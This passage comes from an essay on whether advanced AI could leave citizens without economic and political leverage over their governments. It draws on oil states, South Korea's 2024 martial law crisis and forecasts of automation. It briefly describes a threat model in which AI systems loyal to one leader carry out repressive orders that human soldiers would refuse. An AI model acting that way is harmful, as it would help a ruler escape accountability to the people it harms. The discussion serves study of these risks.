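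Both objections are sound for software that sorts people by patterns in old data. They may be weaker for the kind of agent Page describes, which could follow one person for years and understand their conversations. A government can also respond to a doubtful case with a warning instead of an arrest, so a false alarm doesn't have to create an enemy. People who stay silent because they fear the software are already doing most of what the government wants.

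### Whether votes and laws would be enough

If AI left governments with no other need for ordinary people, those in democracies would still have their votes. Retired people show what votes can do. Most of them neither work nor fight, yet governments in rich countries spend more on their pensions and health care than on almost anything else. This is strong evidence against the idea that states look after only people who are useful to them. But today's workers pay for the pensions and expect to draw them later, so retired people have allies with other kinds of leverage. Nobody knows how a country would vote, or whether anyone would respect the result, if almost everyone lived on payments from the state.

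Votes also need people to enforce them. On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Citizens blocked their way, commanders did not carry out orders to drag the members out, and the members voted to end martial law within about three hours. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April and credited the end of martial law partly to the crowd and the soldiers' half-hearted conduct. Davidson and colleagues fear that AI systems loyal to one leader would carry out orders that human soldiers resist.

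Oil states suggest what people can expect from a ruler who needs neither their taxes nor their votes. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea. The two countries earned similar amounts of oil money per person, and a single autocrat ruled each for decades.

| Deaths per 1,000 live births | 1971 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Oman (child deaths) | 159 | 9 |
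| Equatorial Guinea (infant deaths) | 263 | 109 |

Eibl and Hertog found that such rulers built welfare states where they faced a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine reply that AI would let rulers spot nearly every threat early, and that a ruler who has bought off his people can go back to repressing them. They think a country needs to be democratic before AI arrives, as Norway was before it found oil. The research on oil mostly supports this.

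AI could also strengthen citizens. They could use it to check a politician's claims against the evidence and the politician's earlier statements. Page cites an experiment with about 3,000 people in which using AI to research political questions made them better at telling true statements from false ones, though ordinary internet searches helped about as much. He also describes Rosie, a program that Brazilian activists have used since 2016 to look for suspicious expense claims by members of parliament. Feldstein (2026), in *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, similarly thinks it has become much harder for autocrats to hide corruption, although he agrees that AI has become a crucial tool of repression.

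Evidence of a false expense claim gives people leverage only when they can act on it, such as by voting the member out. A ruler who had nothing to fear from voters or strikers could let them see the evidence. Page adds the condition that the AI must serve the person using it and not the company that made it. Schneier (2026), in *Reclaiming AI for the Public Good*, lists other uses that might help democracy, such as making it easier to run for office or reducing legislators' reliance on lobbyists. He thinks the result will depend mostly on the economic system around AI. The forecasters would agree, but they expect AI to change that system.

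### How fast AI will spread

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that after a new method is invented, companies must build products from it, workers must learn to use them, and organizations must reorganize around them, which usually takes decades. Electric motors, for example, supplied less than 5 percent of the power in American factories in 1899 and about half in 1919. Factory owners gained little at first because they simply replaced the steam engine with one big motor. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and redesigned the building.

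AI has some advantages over electric motors. It runs on computers that offices already own, and a company can make as many copies of a good AI system as it can pay to run. Google's chief executive said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, and two years later it wrote most of the code at DeepMind. Yet people still directed most of the changes there. DeepMind had strong reasons to automate and excellent access to the technology, so a hospital or a tax office will probably take longer.

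Slow change would give people time to find other work and pass laws while they still had plenty of leverage to demand them. But it would only postpone the point at which rulers no longer need people. Losing leverage gradually might even be harder to resist than losing it suddenly, because nobody would know when to strike. Michael had the same worry about the unions in the 1960s.

### What would tell the two views apart

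Drago and Laine say their forecast is coming true when other countries' government revenues start to look like those of Norway and Saudi Arabia. Oil provides about 30 percent of revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia, while taxes on companies provided 11.5 percent of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022. This test is clear and easy to check, but Norway is one of the freest countries in the world, so meeting the test would show only that a government needs its workers less, not that they have lost their leverage.

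| What to watch | If AI makes people dispensable | If the sceptics are right |
|---|---|---|
| Share of working-age people with jobs (about 70 percent in the OECD in 2024) | Falls for years while output grows | May dip, then recovers as new jobs appear |
| Code changes at AI companies that need a human (about 88 percent at DeepMind in 2026) | Falls close to zero | Levels off well above zero |
| Big strikes by people whose work AI can do | Employers keep operating and concede nothing | Strikes still stop production and win concessions |
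| Public spending on people without jobs | Falls even though most voters object | Rises or holds, as voters demand |
| Mass protests where police or soldiers refuse orders | The government survives by using machines | The government falls or gives way |

The first two rows, which will probably change first, show whether anyone still needs people, and the last three show whether people have lost leverage. If even one government survived the defection of its police and soldiers by using machines against a crowd, that would be stronger evidence than any change in employment, because no ruler has ever done this.

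A few more years of full employment would be only weak evidence against these forecasts, since most of the forecasters expect gradual change and *Gradual Disempowerment* sets no date. Von Knebel comes closest to setting one. He thinks large-scale automation is particularly likely in the next five to ten years. If most adults in rich countries still live on their wages in 2036, he will have been wrong about the timing.
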